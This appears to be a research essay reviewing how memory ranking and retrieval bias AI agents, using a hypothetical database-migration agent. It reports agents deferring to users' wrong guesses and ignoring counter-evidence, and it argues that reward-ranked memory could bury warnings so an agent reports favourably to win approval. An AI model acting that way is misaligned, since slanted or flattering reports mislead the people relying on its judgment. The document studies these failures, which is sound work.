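The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.3, so each update moves the utility 30 per cent of the way towards the latest reward. A new record starts at 0. If every task that uses it earns a reward of 1, its utility rises to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66, and passes 0.9 after seven tasks. A reward of 0 on the next task would lower it to about 0.64, and four more successes would be needed to bring it back above 0.9.

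### An example with six notes

Suppose six of the migration agent's notes pass the similarity filter, and the agent has room for three. Notes A, B and C record clean trials. Note D records the lost data, E the slowdown under load, and F a failed attempt to restore a backup. The notes on failed trials are, on average, very slightly more similar to the query than the notes on clean ones, but they have much lower utilities. The table gives each note's combined score for three values of $\lambda$, with the three notes retrieved at each value in bold. The numbers are invented, and the z-scores use the average and spread of these six notes.

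| Note | Similarity | Utility | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clean) | 0.80 | 0.9 | **1.30** | **1.32** | **1.32** |
| B (clean) | 0.70 | 0.8 | −0.04 | **0.45** | **0.75** |
| C (clean) | 0.60 | 0.7 | −1.39 | −0.41 | **0.18** |
| D (lost data) | 0.78 | 0.3 | **1.03** | **0.04** | −0.55 |
| E (slow under load) | 0.72 | 0.2 | **0.22** | −0.55 | −1.02 |
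| F (failed restore) | 0.62 | 0.4 | −1.12 | −0.85 | −0.68 |

When only similarity counts, the agent retrieves one clean trial and two failures. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it retrieves two clean trials and the note about lost data, and at $\lambda = 0.8$ it retrieves only clean trials. If the agent again starts at even odds, doubling them for each clean trial and halving them for each failure, its confidence in the system would be 33, 67 and 89 per cent respectively. With all six notes, it would be 50 per cent.

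The retrieved notes change in jumps. Note B replaces E once $\lambda$ passes about 0.11, and C replaces D at about 0.61. Between those values, the developer could adjust the weight without changing which notes the agent sees.

The similarity filter can limit the effect. If it passed only the five most similar notes, it would exclude C, and the agent would see at least one failure for any value of $\lambda$.

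What an agent retrieves also depends on the details of the scoring formula. MemQ, a later system (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), also adds similarity to utility, but without converting them to z-scores. In the example, the similarities range only from 0.60 to 0.80, while the utilities range from 0.2 to 0.9. With equal weights, differences in utility therefore outweigh differences in similarity, and the three clean trials take all three places. Under MemRL's formula, the note about lost data still got a place with equal weights.

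### Why a warning might earn little

The example assumes that the failed trials have low utilities. They plausibly would, given how these systems work, but this is an inference rather than an experimental finding.

Suppose the agent is rewarded for finishing the task. When it retrieves a note about a clean trial, it writes a favourable report, the manager approves the migration, and the note earns a reward of 1. When it retrieves the note about lost data, it may recommend a delay, which leaves the task unfinished and earns the note 0, even if the delay saved the company's billing records. Over many such tasks, the utilities of notes about clean trials would rise, while those of warnings that led the agent to stop would remain low.

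Zhang and colleagues prove that, under stable conditions, a record's expected utility approaches the average reward from the tasks that use it. If rewards are either 0 or 1, a utility of 0.3 means that about three in ten of those tasks succeeded. Utility is therefore a reasonable estimate of whether the agent will finish a task, but it doesn't measure whether finishing is the right decision.

The proof also assumes that the agent keeps retrieving the record. In the example with $\lambda = 0.8$, the three failures stay out of the top three, so their utilities stop changing. If the note about lost data had a low score only because of two unlucky tasks early on, that score might never recover.

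MemQ addresses this by sometimes ignoring the ranking and choosing at random from the records that pass the similarity filter. A random draw of three of the six notes would include at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. How much this helps depends on how often the system chooses at random.

MemQ also starts each new record at the average utility of the records the agent had retrieved when writing it. If the agent had retrieved notes A, B and C when it discovered another fault, its warning about that fault would start at 0.8, compared with 0 in MemRL. But if it had retrieved the three failures instead, the warning would start at only 0.3, so this rule can help or hurt.

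In both systems, each record has a utility that does not depend on the agent's current goal. If the manager changes her mind and asks the agent for reasons to reject the migration, the query changes, but the notes that helped win approval in the past keep their high utilities and their advantage in the ranking. The slant would come from the agent's earlier goals and might even work against its current one.

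The argument depends on what earns the reward. If the company rewarded accurate reports, a warning that led to a justified delay would earn 1, and the same formula would move it up the ranking. Approval is a poor measure of accuracy, because the manager may approve a system that later loses data. Zhang and colleagues warn that false success signals like this can give bad records high utilities and spread the errors to later tasks. They add that developers can delete such records once they find them. The danger is greater if the agent scores its own work.

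### What the experiments support

In published tests, ranking memories by past reward helped agents complete more tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested MemRL on programming, operating-system and database tasks, a simulated household and a set of difficult exam questions. Over ten rounds, it solved an average of 79.8 per cent of tasks at least once, compared with 76.0 per cent for MemP, the strongest competing memory system, and 69.9 per cent for ordinary retrieval by similarity. On new tasks, MemRL scored 79.4 per cent and MemP 76.6 per cent.

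Of the values of $\lambda$ tested, 0.5 gave the best performance. Using similarity alone retrieved records that looked relevant but didn't help the agent, and giving utility too much weight made performance unstable. A developer who tunes the system for success therefore has some reason to avoid the high values at which the example loses all its warnings. But the weight that is best for completing tasks may not be best for judging a database system fairly.

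MemQ's results are consistent with this. Liao and colleagues report that MemQ averaged a 56.2 per cent success rate on new tasks across five benchmarks, compared with 53.2 per cent for MemRL. On one programming benchmark, the agent solved 42.9 per cent of new tasks when it ranked records by similarity alone, 45.7 per cent when it used utility alone and 51.4 per cent when it combined the two.

These benchmarks reward agents for completing a task or giving a correct answer. On the exam questions, a record's utility rises when it leads the agent to the right answer, whichever answer that is. On the household tasks, an agent gets no credit for deciding to leave the apple where it is. The gains therefore count against any claim that ranking by reward is harmful in general, but they don't show what happens when the correct decision is to stop.

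Zhang and colleagues also examined whether MemRL retains useful records of failed attempts. About 12 per cent of records with utilities between 0.9 and 1.0 came from failures. Evidently, a warning from a failed attempt can have a high utility if it helps the agent do better next time.

The six records described in detail all come from operating-system tasks. One is a warning that a text-editing command had skipped commented-out lines. Another is advice to check that a user and group exist before assigning files to them. The agent retrieved the six records 266 times in total and completed the task 249 of those times.

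All six lessons explain how to finish the job, and none gives a reason to abandon it. This is what we would expect if the argument is right, but six examples chosen to show useful failures are weak evidence. A simpler explanation is that, after a failed attempt, MemRL prompts a language model to describe what went wrong and how to improve on similar tasks, so its notes naturally contain advice on succeeding.

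Liao and colleagues found that a larger share of high-utility records than of other records came from successful attempts, though some high-utility records came from failed ones. This also fits the argument, but it would be equally likely if records of failed attempts were simply less useful.

These results are also hard to apply to the migration because the analyses sort records only by whether the attempt failed, not by whether the evidence was unfavourable. In MemRL, a failure is a task that the agent did not complete. The note about lost data could come from a task the agent completed perfectly, if its job was to run a trial and report the result.

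The distinction suggests that the warnings most at risk of not being retrieved would be those that give the agent a reason to stop, such as "The network dropped and we lost data, and we found no fix." A warning that helps the agent carry on, such as "The network dropped and we lost data, so turn on write logging first," could still receive a high utility. To test the argument, a researcher would need tasks in which stopping is sometimes correct, and would have to compare the effects of rewarding completion and rewarding accuracy.

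### When one-sided retrieval misleads

At $\lambda = 0.8$, the migration agent sees three clean trials and no failures. Its conclusion should depend on how likely it would have been to see a failure if there had been one.

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) models how a goal can tilt what people remember. In the model, a person may receive bad news about their own ability and can influence the chance of remembering it later. They have a reason to forget it, because their future self is prone to give up too easily and will try harder if it feels confident. The future self cannot recover the forgotten news, but it knows that it tends to forget bad news and takes that into account. The person can forget news but cannot invent it, so any bad news they remember is genuine.

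Let $q$ be the probability that there is no bad news, and $p$ the probability of recalling bad news if it exists. Someone who recalls none should believe that there was none with probability

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-p)}$$

Suppose the migration agent reviews 100 database systems, 50 of which have a serious fault recorded in its notes, so $q = 0.5$. Its retriever returns the record of a fault only one time in five, so $p = 0.2$. The agent will see the fault in 10 of the 50 bad systems and miss it in the other 40. It will find no fault in 90 systems, of which only 50 are sound. When it finds nothing, it should be 56 per cent confident that the system is sound.

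An agent that completely neglects selection treats the records it retrieved as if nothing had been left out, so it would be 100 per cent confident in all 90. Bénabou and Tirole allow for intermediate cases by multiplying the term $(1-q)(1-p)$ by a number between 0, for complete neglect, and 1, for full correction. At 0.5, the agent in this example would be 71 per cent confident.

The agent's beliefs will be too favourable on average only if it retrieves selectively and fails to account for this. If it always retrieved the record of a fault when there was one, finding none would prove the system sound, and it could safely trust its retrieval. If it retrieved selectively but corrected for this in full, it would be too confident about the 40 faulty systems it had missed and not confident enough about the 50 sound ones, but these errors would be equal in total and cancel out.

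Selection still leads to worse decisions after a full correction, because the agent has lost information. Suppose the company approves a system only if the agent is at least 90 per cent confident in it. With perfect retrieval, the company would approve the 50 sound systems and no others. If the agent neglects selection, the company would approve 90, including 40 faulty ones. If the agent corrects for selection, the company would approve none, because the agent cannot tell the sound systems from the faulty ones it missed. Bénabou and Tirole describe the same problem in people, who may doubt their real successes because they know they tend to forget their failures.

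Bénabou and Tirole consider it implausible that people completely ignore how selective their own memory is. Someone who regularly forgets bad news will probably notice the habit, or hear about it from others. An AI agent may have less opportunity to notice. In MemRL's programming tasks, the prompt includes each retrieved record and its similarity score, but not its utility or the records that ranked too low to be retrieved. The prompt for the operating-system and database tasks includes a sensible warning that past experiences are "not guaranteed solutions", but doesn't explain how the system chose them.

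A 2022 model by Fudenberg and colleagues may therefore describe such an agent better. Amelio and Zimmermann explain that it concerns someone who remembers only some past experiences and acts as if the others never happened. If that person's memory favours flattering experiences, their beliefs remain too flattering in the long run, and they make worse decisions.

Even if a developer tells the agent that its retriever favours certain records, to correct for this properly the agent also needs an estimate of $p$, which depends on the query, the weight on utility, the number of records it retrieves and what else is in the store. Searching more widely is often simpler, because it raises $p$.

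The way an agent writes its notes can also reduce the tilt. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, when good and bad news on unrelated matters arrive together, people are more likely to remember the whole experience, and their beliefs about the unwelcome part become more accurate. The migration agent could similarly keep the results of all its trials in a single note, so that a search for clean runs would also return the record of lost data.

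## Do retrieval models favour text that confirms the query?

Retrieval models favour text that agrees with the query under some conditions, but the effect is often small. If two notes differ only in whether they affirm or deny a claim, a dense retriever tends to score them almost equally. It favours one note over the other when the query uses that note's vocabulary. It also favours answers to which its underlying language model already assigns a high probability, even if the query never mentions them. Most of the evidence comes from searches of news, encyclopedia and medical text, so conclusions about an agent's notes are partly inference.

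Without the experiments, one could reasonably expect either result. Suppose the migration agent searches for "the new database system kept its data when the network dropped". A note that the system kept its data and a note that it did not would both share nearly all their words with the query, so a dense retriever might return them together. But notes on clean and failed trials usually differ in more of their wording. One might contain "stable" and the other "corrupted", in which case the retriever could rank the clean trial higher because the query describes a success, as in the earlier example with two-number embeddings.

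### A claim and its denial

In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built about 63,000 pairs of documents that differ mainly in one claim. To make each pair, they had a language model rewrite the passage supporting the claim so that the document supported the opposite. In one pair, a child's white blood cell count returns to normal in the original document but often remains elevated in the edited one.

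The researchers searched for the topic of each pair and compared the two scores. Two dense retrievers, Qwen3 and Jina, scored the original higher in 56 and 52 per cent of pairs, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, scored the original higher in 69 per cent of pairs, and in 84 per cent of those with the smallest edits. BM25 doesn't account for negation either. A likely explanation is that the edits removed words that also appeared in the query.

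Some of the near-ties may come from incomplete edits. Two people checked a sample of 120 pairs. One judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88 per cent of them, and the other in 58 per cent. The queries named a topic without taking a side, so the experiment doesn't show how retrievers respond when a query asserts either claim.

An agent could also explicitly ask for arguments on one side. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested three embedding models on queries that combined a claim with an instruction such as "Find statements rejecting". None of the models followed the instruction reliably. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7 per cent of the retrieved arguments addressed the right claim but took the wrong side. Deleting the word that named the requested side hardly changed the similarity scores.

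The researchers then trained the models on pairs of arguments, one on the requested side and one on the wrong side, to move the first closer to the query and the second further away. Qwen3's error rate fell to 2 per cent, but the model became worse at matching the topic. On another test set, the share of its results that took the right side of the wrong claim rose from 5.6 to 12.9 per cent. More varied training examples reduced this problem for Qwen3, but made the other two models retrieve many arguments on the wrong side again.

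If the migration agent uses an ordinary embedding model, it will therefore get similar results whether it asks for evidence that the system is reliable or evidence that it isn't. This limits how much a directional goal can bias retrieval through such requests, but it also means that a careful agent can't rely on asking for counter-evidence. Training the retriever to follow these requests removes both limits, because it can then return only failed trials or only clean ones, depending on the request.

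Medical researchers also need to find evidence against a claim. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) tested five systems on 188 scientific claims, 124 with supporting abstracts and 64 with contradicting ones. A search scored 1 if the first correct document ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, 1/3 if it ranked third, and so on. One system sent a dense retriever 25 versions of each query, many containing phrases such as "no effect of". Its average score was 0.988 for finding supporting abstracts and 0.023 for finding contradicting ones.

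Sahoo and colleagues attribute this failure to embeddings that do not distinguish a statement from its negation, but their other results suggest that this is only part of the cause. Another of their systems also used a dense retriever and scored 0.766 on contradiction. It kept only sentences with explicit negations, such as "no evidence of", before a language model checked for contradictions. BM25 scored 0.109 without such a filter and 0.750 in a system with one, so the filter seems to matter more than the choice between embeddings and keywords. The researchers also suspect that the failed system found some contradictions but then ranked them lower because of its final ranking formula.

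A negation filter could backfire on the migration agent's notes. It would keep "We lost no data" and discard "We lost data", because only the first contains a negation. Contradictions are also harder to find in a large collection. Human assessors checked eight systems that had searched about 30 million PubMed abstracts. Under the strict standard, the best system had a precision of about 8 per cent for contradicting evidence.

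### The vocabulary of the query

A query that asserts a claim shifts the results towards that claim. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers searched with a statement of one side of a debate, such as "ChatGPT will do more harm than good", and then with the opposing statement. Every retriever tested returned relatively more documents supporting the side stated in the query. The researchers call this "retriever sycophancy", although the retriever only compares texts and has no information about the user beyond the query.

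This fits with the near-ties between claims and denials. Abrishamchian and colleagues reversed one claim in a document and kept almost everything else the same. Real documents on opposite sides of a debate also differ in their examples, concerns and wording. An article on ChatGPT's harms might discuss cheating and lost jobs, while one on its benefits might discuss tutoring and productivity. An embedding model can detect those differences even if it handles "not" badly.

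Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, measured how much a milder slant in the query matters. They used about 17,000 news articles, split equally between left-leaning and right-leaning sources on each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning query about the same aspect of the same story. In one pair, the left-leaning query asked how a higher minimum wage would help low-income workers despite some job losses, while the right-leaning query asked about job losses and the effects on small businesses.

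For each search, the researchers subtracted the share of left-leaning articles in the top ten from the share of right-leaning ones. They then calculated the difference between the two queries in each pair, which would be 2 if each query retrieved only articles from its own side. The average difference ranged from 0.023 to 0.045 across five dense retrievers and BM25. All six favoured the query's side, and the differences were statistically significant.

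The effect is small. Replacing one left-leaning article in the top ten with a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2, so a difference of 0.045 amounts to one such replacement in every four or five pairs of searches, and 0.023 to one in about nine. A gap remained for every retriever after the researchers adjusted for how partisan each query's vocabulary was, so single words explain only part of the effect. The researchers also found a lean in searches based on real Reddit questions, though the two political groups there often asked about different things.

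The migration agent's queries could be more one-sided than these. Both minimum-wage queries mention job losses, for example, whereas an agent seeking approval might write only about stability and speed. How much further this would tilt the results is unknown, but it probably depends on how differently the agent described its clean and failed trials.

People choose one-sided queries too. Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that people's existing beliefs influence their search terms, which then return narrow results that limit how much people change their minds. They call this the "narrow search effect". Algorithms that returned broader results led people to update their beliefs more.

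But a one-sided search doesn't always strengthen a belief. In an experiment in *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?*, researchers told some participants to look for confirmation of misinformation about South Korea and ethnic Koreans living in Japan. Searching online reduced false beliefs on average, whatever the participants' goal. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had been told to look for confirmation of it. By contrast, *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that, in its first study, searching made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate false or misleading news as true. It also made them 7.2 points more likely to rate true news as true.

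These studies involve different topics and measure beliefs after people have read the results, so they don't isolate the effect of retrieval. They may disagree because the web contains many corrections of some false claims and few of others. Results from a memory store would also depend on what it contains. If 11 of 12 notes describe failed trials, a query for four notes must return at least three failures, even if it is worded to find successes.

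### Answers the model already expects

A retriever can also favour text that gives an answer the query doesn't contain. Dense retrievers start from language models that have already learned many facts, so the query's embedding may partly reflect the answer the model would predict. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested this with pairs of one-sentence passages.

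One query asks for Mukul Roy's country of citizenship. The two passages are identical except that one gives his citizenship as India, the answer in the dataset, and the other as Bulgaria. A retriever that matched only the person and the type of fact would score them about equally.

The researchers measured the model's expectation separately from its search results. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Mukul Roy is a citizen of" and calculated

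$$x = \log p(\text{India}) - \log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each word as the next one, or as the missing word for models that fill in blanks. They then subtracted the retrieval score of the Bulgaria passage from that of the India passage. If the retriever searches partly by expected answer, this difference should grow with $x$.

Expectation correlated positively with the score differences for all eight retrievers, each tested on 1,000 examples. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for DPR, an early dense retriever, to 0.52 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding, so expectation accounts for about 4 to 27 per cent of the variation in the score differences. DPR scored the expected answer higher in 62.5 per cent of pairs, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding did so in 94.6 per cent.

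In a harder test, only one passage gave the right type of fact, while the other contained the expected answer. The first still gave Roy's citizenship as Bulgaria, and the second said that he "died in India", which doesn't answer the query. The correlations were lower, between 0.13 and 0.30, but still positive for every retriever. The larger Qwen3 model scored the passage with the wrong type of fact higher in 65 per cent of pairs, and DPR did so in 37 per cent. The results varied greatly with the type of fact, from 0 to 100 per cent for Qwen3.

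The test included only examples in which the model already favoured the standard answer, so these percentages don't apply to searches in general. Most of the alternative answers were also false, and a model that prefers India to Bulgaria isn't making a mistake if Roy is Indian. The sentences came from templates, and every answer was a single token, the unit of text that a language model processes. Real passages are longer and often mention several people and places.

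To address some of these limits, Avigad and colleagues also tested the retrievers on ordinary passages, using questions with several correct answers. Although all the answers were equally correct, every retriever tended to rank evidence higher when it supported an answer to which its model assigned a higher probability. This is closer to the problem an agent would face, because the lower-ranked evidence is true and relevant.

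Search-by-answer bias resembles confirmation bias in that it favours something the model has already learned. It isn't sycophancy, because the user has expressed no view, and the retriever has no goal that depends on whether Roy is Indian.

### What the search returns and what the model makes of it

A slanted question can affect an answer twice, because the system may use it both to retrieve documents and to prompt the language model. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) isolated the second effect in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* by choosing the documents instead of letting the system retrieve them.

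They asked health questions in three ways. The neutral version might be "Can dupixent treat eczema?" Another version presupposed the correct answer, for example by adding that a doctor had said the drug works. The third presupposed the wrong answer, for example by expressing disbelief that the drug works. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 correctly answered 27 general health questions when given either no document or one.

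| Document supplied | Question presupposes the correct answer | Neutral question | Question presupposes the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Helpful | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| Harmful | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |

The question's wording mattered most when the model had no document. When it had one, the document's quality mattered much more than the wording. For the neutral question, the difference between a helpful and a harmful document was about 60 percentage points, while the largest difference due to wording, with the same type of document, was about 18 points.

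Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that models answer most accurately when the question presupposes the correct answer, less accurately when it is neutral, and least accurately when it presupposes the wrong answer. Their tables contain exceptions. With helpful documents on COVID-19, for example, GPT-5 was right 86.0 per cent of the time when the question presupposed the correct answer and 95.8 per cent when it presupposed the wrong one.

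They also tested models with misleading and helpful documents together. Given only a false document that another model had written to mislead, GPT-4.1 answered 1.7 per cent of the general health questions correctly, even when the question presupposed the correct answer. Adding one helpful document raised this to 39 or 45 per cent, depending on the order of the documents. Retrieving even one piece of counter-evidence can therefore make a large difference. However, the misleading documents in this test were false, while the migration agent's notes on clean trials would be true but incomplete.

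In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) let the slanted question affect both retrieval and reading. They altered 3,610 factual questions without changing the correct answers. One became "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" With the dense retriever Contriever, accuracy fell from 45.8 per cent on the original questions to 39.5 per cent on the altered ones. We can't tell from this drop how much of the harm came from worse documents and how much from the model accepting the false premise. A third of the altered questions contained no false belief, only an irrelevant extra sentence.

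Liu and colleagues also tested retrieval alone. For 2,728 of the altered questions, Contriever's first 100 results included a passage with the correct answer. On these questions, they compared two rerankers, models that reorder results after the initial search. A standard reranker put a passage with the correct answer first for 36.5 per cent of the questions, while one they had trained to find evidence that withstands false premises did so for 48.3 per cent. Useful evidence was therefore often available but ranked too low.

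Replacing the standard reranker with the trained one raised accuracy on the altered questions from 40.9 to 52.6 per cent. Accuracy on the original questions also rose, from 46.1 to 53.9 per cent, so most of the improvement was not specific to slanted questions. But the gap between original and altered questions narrowed from 5.2 to 1.3 points, which suggests that the training also made the system less sensitive to a question's wording.

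### Which biases would affect a memory store?

Dense retrievers for agent memory use the same kind of embeddings, so they would probably handle negation in an agent's notes poorly too. This would make it harder for the migration agent to find failed trials when it searches for them, though it wouldn't by itself favour clean trials. When the retriever returns only three or four notes, small differences in wording could determine whether the agent sees clean trials or failed ones.

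Search-by-answer bias should matter most when the notes concern things the embedding model learned in training. If the billing software moved from a famous database system to an obscure one, the model might rank the outdated note first for a query about which system the software uses. The model's training data wouldn't include the result of a private trial last Tuesday, though the model might still treat some outcomes as more likely than others.

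A document's length and layout could distort retrieval more. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested six dense retrievers on pairs of documents that contained the same fact. The retrievers tended to give higher scores to documents that were shorter, used the query's exact words, put the fact near the beginning or repeated the subject's name. Of the 24 results (four biases for each of six retrievers), 21 were statistically significant, and the preference for short documents was the strongest bias.

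The record of a clean trial may need only one line, such as "Trial 4 of the new database system ran without errors." The record of a failed trial might take up a page, with the data loss mentioned halfway down. A dense retriever could then favour the clean trial's record even if the query were neutral and the agent had no stake in the answer. Goyal and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite the query reduced the number of significant biases from 21 to 13. But a model that knows the agent's goal could introduce a new bias when it rewrites the query.

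Of these retrieval biases, only the bias towards the query's vocabulary could readily change direction with the agent's goal. This would happen if the goal changed how the agent worded its queries, and the effect might build up if the agent wrote new queries over several rounds. Sensitivity to slanted questions would also affect how an agent reads the notes it retrieves, but it would not explain why a note was not retrieved.

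None of these biases requires motivation. A dense retriever returns the same notes for the same query whether the agent is seeking approval or rejection, unless the goal affects the score through something other than the query, as it can when a system ranks notes by past reward. The migration agent might miss the note about lost data simply because the note was too long.

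## Do AI agents search for evidence that confirms their hypothesis?

Some models do. In one experiment, a user suggested a wrong answer before the search began. Two OpenAI models then searched mostly for that answer and often missed the evidence against it. Three Anthropic models answered about as accurately as they had without the suggestion. Other models found the counter-evidence but didn't open it, or opened it and still gave the wrong answer.

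A retriever ranks texts once it has a query, but the agent writes the queries, chooses which results to open and decides when to stop. It can favour its hypothesis at any of these points. The experiments in this section test for confirmation bias or deference to the user. They don't test for motivated reasoning, because the agents have no stake in which answer is true.

### A wrong guess from the user

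In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models in small fictional worlds. For each world, a program made up names, dates and relationships that the models could not know from training, and wrote them into 19 to 29 very short documents. The program also labelled each document with the answer it supported, so the researchers could follow the evidence through every step of a search.

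One question asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents, presented as firsthand records from the time, named Dagny Vantiel, the correct answer, and three later records named Maren Corvane. The agent could take up to eight actions before answering. With each action, it could either run a keyword search, which returned up to three titles with short snippets, or open one document in full.

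Each model worked through 200 worlds twice, once with only the question and once with the question and a wrong guess from the user. The user said they believed the answer was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

Accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and by 42.0 points for its GPT-5.6 Sol. It fell by 34.0 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, 21.5 for MiniMax M2.5, 21.2 for Z.AI's GLM-5 and 15.2 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Xiao and Yu detected no loss for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. They left the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, out of this comparison because too many of its responses were empty.

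### Three points of failure

An agent surfaces a document when its search returns that document, and opens the document when it reads it in full. The table shows how often agents surfaced and opened at least one document supporting the correct answer, first without the user's guess and then with it. The last column covers only trials in which the agent opened such a document.

| Model | Surfaced counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Gave the wrong answer after opening it |
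|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| GLM-5 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% → 0% |

Luna's and Sol's searches usually failed to return the counter-evidence. When Luna was given the wrong guess, 79 per cent of its queries contained the suggested name, compared with 14 per cent without it. The share of its searches that returned more documents for the wrong answer than for the right one rose from 40 to 84 per cent. When Luna's searches did return counter-evidence, it always opened it and usually answered correctly.

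This may not reflect any preference for the user's answer. A keyword search for "Maren Corvane" ranks documents that contain her name higher, and most of those credit her. Xiao and Yu note that they cannot tell whether the agent was looking for support or just copying the name into its query. The result is similar to the vocabulary effect in the previous section, except that here the agent wrote the one-sided query.

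Qwen3-Next's searches turned up counter-evidence nearly as often with the guess as without it, but the model opened counter-evidence in only 39 per cent of the trials in which it turned up, compared with 77 per cent without the guess. The snippets often included the names, so the model may have dismissed a document because its snippet already showed that it named someone else.

MiniMax M2.5 shows the third kind of failure. When the user suggested a wrong answer, it still opened counter-evidence in about two-thirds of trials, but it gave the user's answer in 45 per cent of those. Without a suggestion, it made the same error in 23 per cent of the trials where it opened counter-evidence, so part of the problem is that it often fails to prefer firsthand records to later ones. GLM-5's error rate rose more, from 1 per cent without a suggestion to 25 per cent with one.

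Agents also fail to use evidence in larger tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that research agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of more than 25,000 runs. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports that agents often kept the original answer after researchers removed or reversed the evidence for it in a dataset. Claude agents averaged 95 per cent accuracy by the usual measure but only 41 per cent on a measure of whether their answers depended on the evidence. Hiding the names of genes made agents respond more to reversed evidence, which suggests that they had been relying on what they already knew about those genes.

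### The user's guess or the agent's own

Luna's behaviour could be confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy. When the user suggested the correct answer instead, Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 points, the largest gain of any model. An agent that simply follows the user's suggestions would show both effects.

Xiao and Yu also asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the effect was statistically detectable only for GLM-5. An agent asked to guess the author of a fictional work has nothing to base the guess on, so it may treat the guess as unimportant. A hypothesis that an agent has formed from evidence might have more influence, so this result is only weak evidence that agents are influenced less by their own ideas than by users' ideas.

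In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) first asked each model to answer real questions without searching. They then put a wrong answer from this step back into the conversation as a tentative guess and let the model search about 100,000 documents with a dense retriever.

On 100 questions, the wrong guess raised the share of final answers that repeated it from 2 to 10 per cent for Qwen3.5 and from 3 to 21 per cent for Nemotron, both open-weight models. But it did not reduce the average share of correct pages the agents retrieved, which went from 50 to 51 per cent for Qwen3.5 and from 25 to 31 per cent for Nemotron. Accuracy went from 29 to 26 per cent for Qwen3.5 and from 13 to 19 per cent for Nemotron, so most of the answers that repeated the guess seem to have replaced other failures rather than correct answers.

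This differs from the large drop in surfacing for the GPT-5.6 models. The two studies used different models, retrievers, questions and sources for the guess, and any of these could explain the difference. For instance, a dense retriever can return a relevant page that doesn't contain the name in the query.

In a separate test without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave models passages that contained the correct answer. Nemotron answered 73.2 per cent of questions correctly when the conversation contained no earlier answer. Its accuracy fell to 57.2 per cent when the conversation included the model's own wrong answer, stated confidently, and to 40.3 per cent when a user insisted on that answer and asked for confirmation. The insistent user lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 94.9 to 82.4 per cent, while the model's own confident wrong answer lowered it by only 2 points.

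Pressure from a user harmed the model's answers more than its own earlier answer did, at least with these wordings. The insistent message changed both the speaker and the request, so the test doesn't show which mattered more. Many of gpt-oss's new failures were refusals to answer, and in those cases the model may simply have been declining to confirm the user's claim.

### Result order and dead ends

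An agent can miss evidence even when nobody has suggested an answer. In another set of worlds, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results to contain one document supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one irrelevant document. They changed only whether the document supporting the wrong answer came before or after the one supporting the right answer. The agent had three actions in total, so it could not read much.

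Putting the document for the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models choose that answer more often, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. The result for Fable 5 was uncertain because of missing responses. Opus 5 had resisted the user's wrong guess, but the order of the documents changed its rate of wrong answers by 26 percentage points. With the document for the wrong answer first, it gave that answer in 43 per cent of the 142 trials in which it didn't open the document for the right answer, and in none of the 58 trials in which it did.

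When the researchers instead put all the evidence in the prompt, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next. The two tests also differed in how much evidence the agents saw, so order may not be the only reason for the different results. But they suggest that a retriever's ranking can influence an agent even among the records it returns, because the agent may open only the first one. An agent that finds a supporting document early might also run similar queries and stop searching early. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) addresses this risk by estimating which conclusion the whole pool of documents supports.

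Records of past work can also keep an agent searching in the wrong direction. In a third set of worlds, the answer required following a chain of four documents. Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of ten searches along a different chain that did not lead to the answer, then told them to continue. For comparison, other trials began with no history or with ten searches of similar length on unrelated documents. They counted an agent as having changed course if at least one later search returned mostly documents from the useful chain.

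Qwen3-Next changed course in every trial without a history, in 87 per cent of trials with an unrelated history, and in 23.5 per cent of trials with a dead-end history. The length of the history therefore explains 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and its content explains the other 63.5. Seven other models changed course less often after a dead-end history than after an unrelated one, by 3.6 to 17.4 points, and MiniMax showed no difference.

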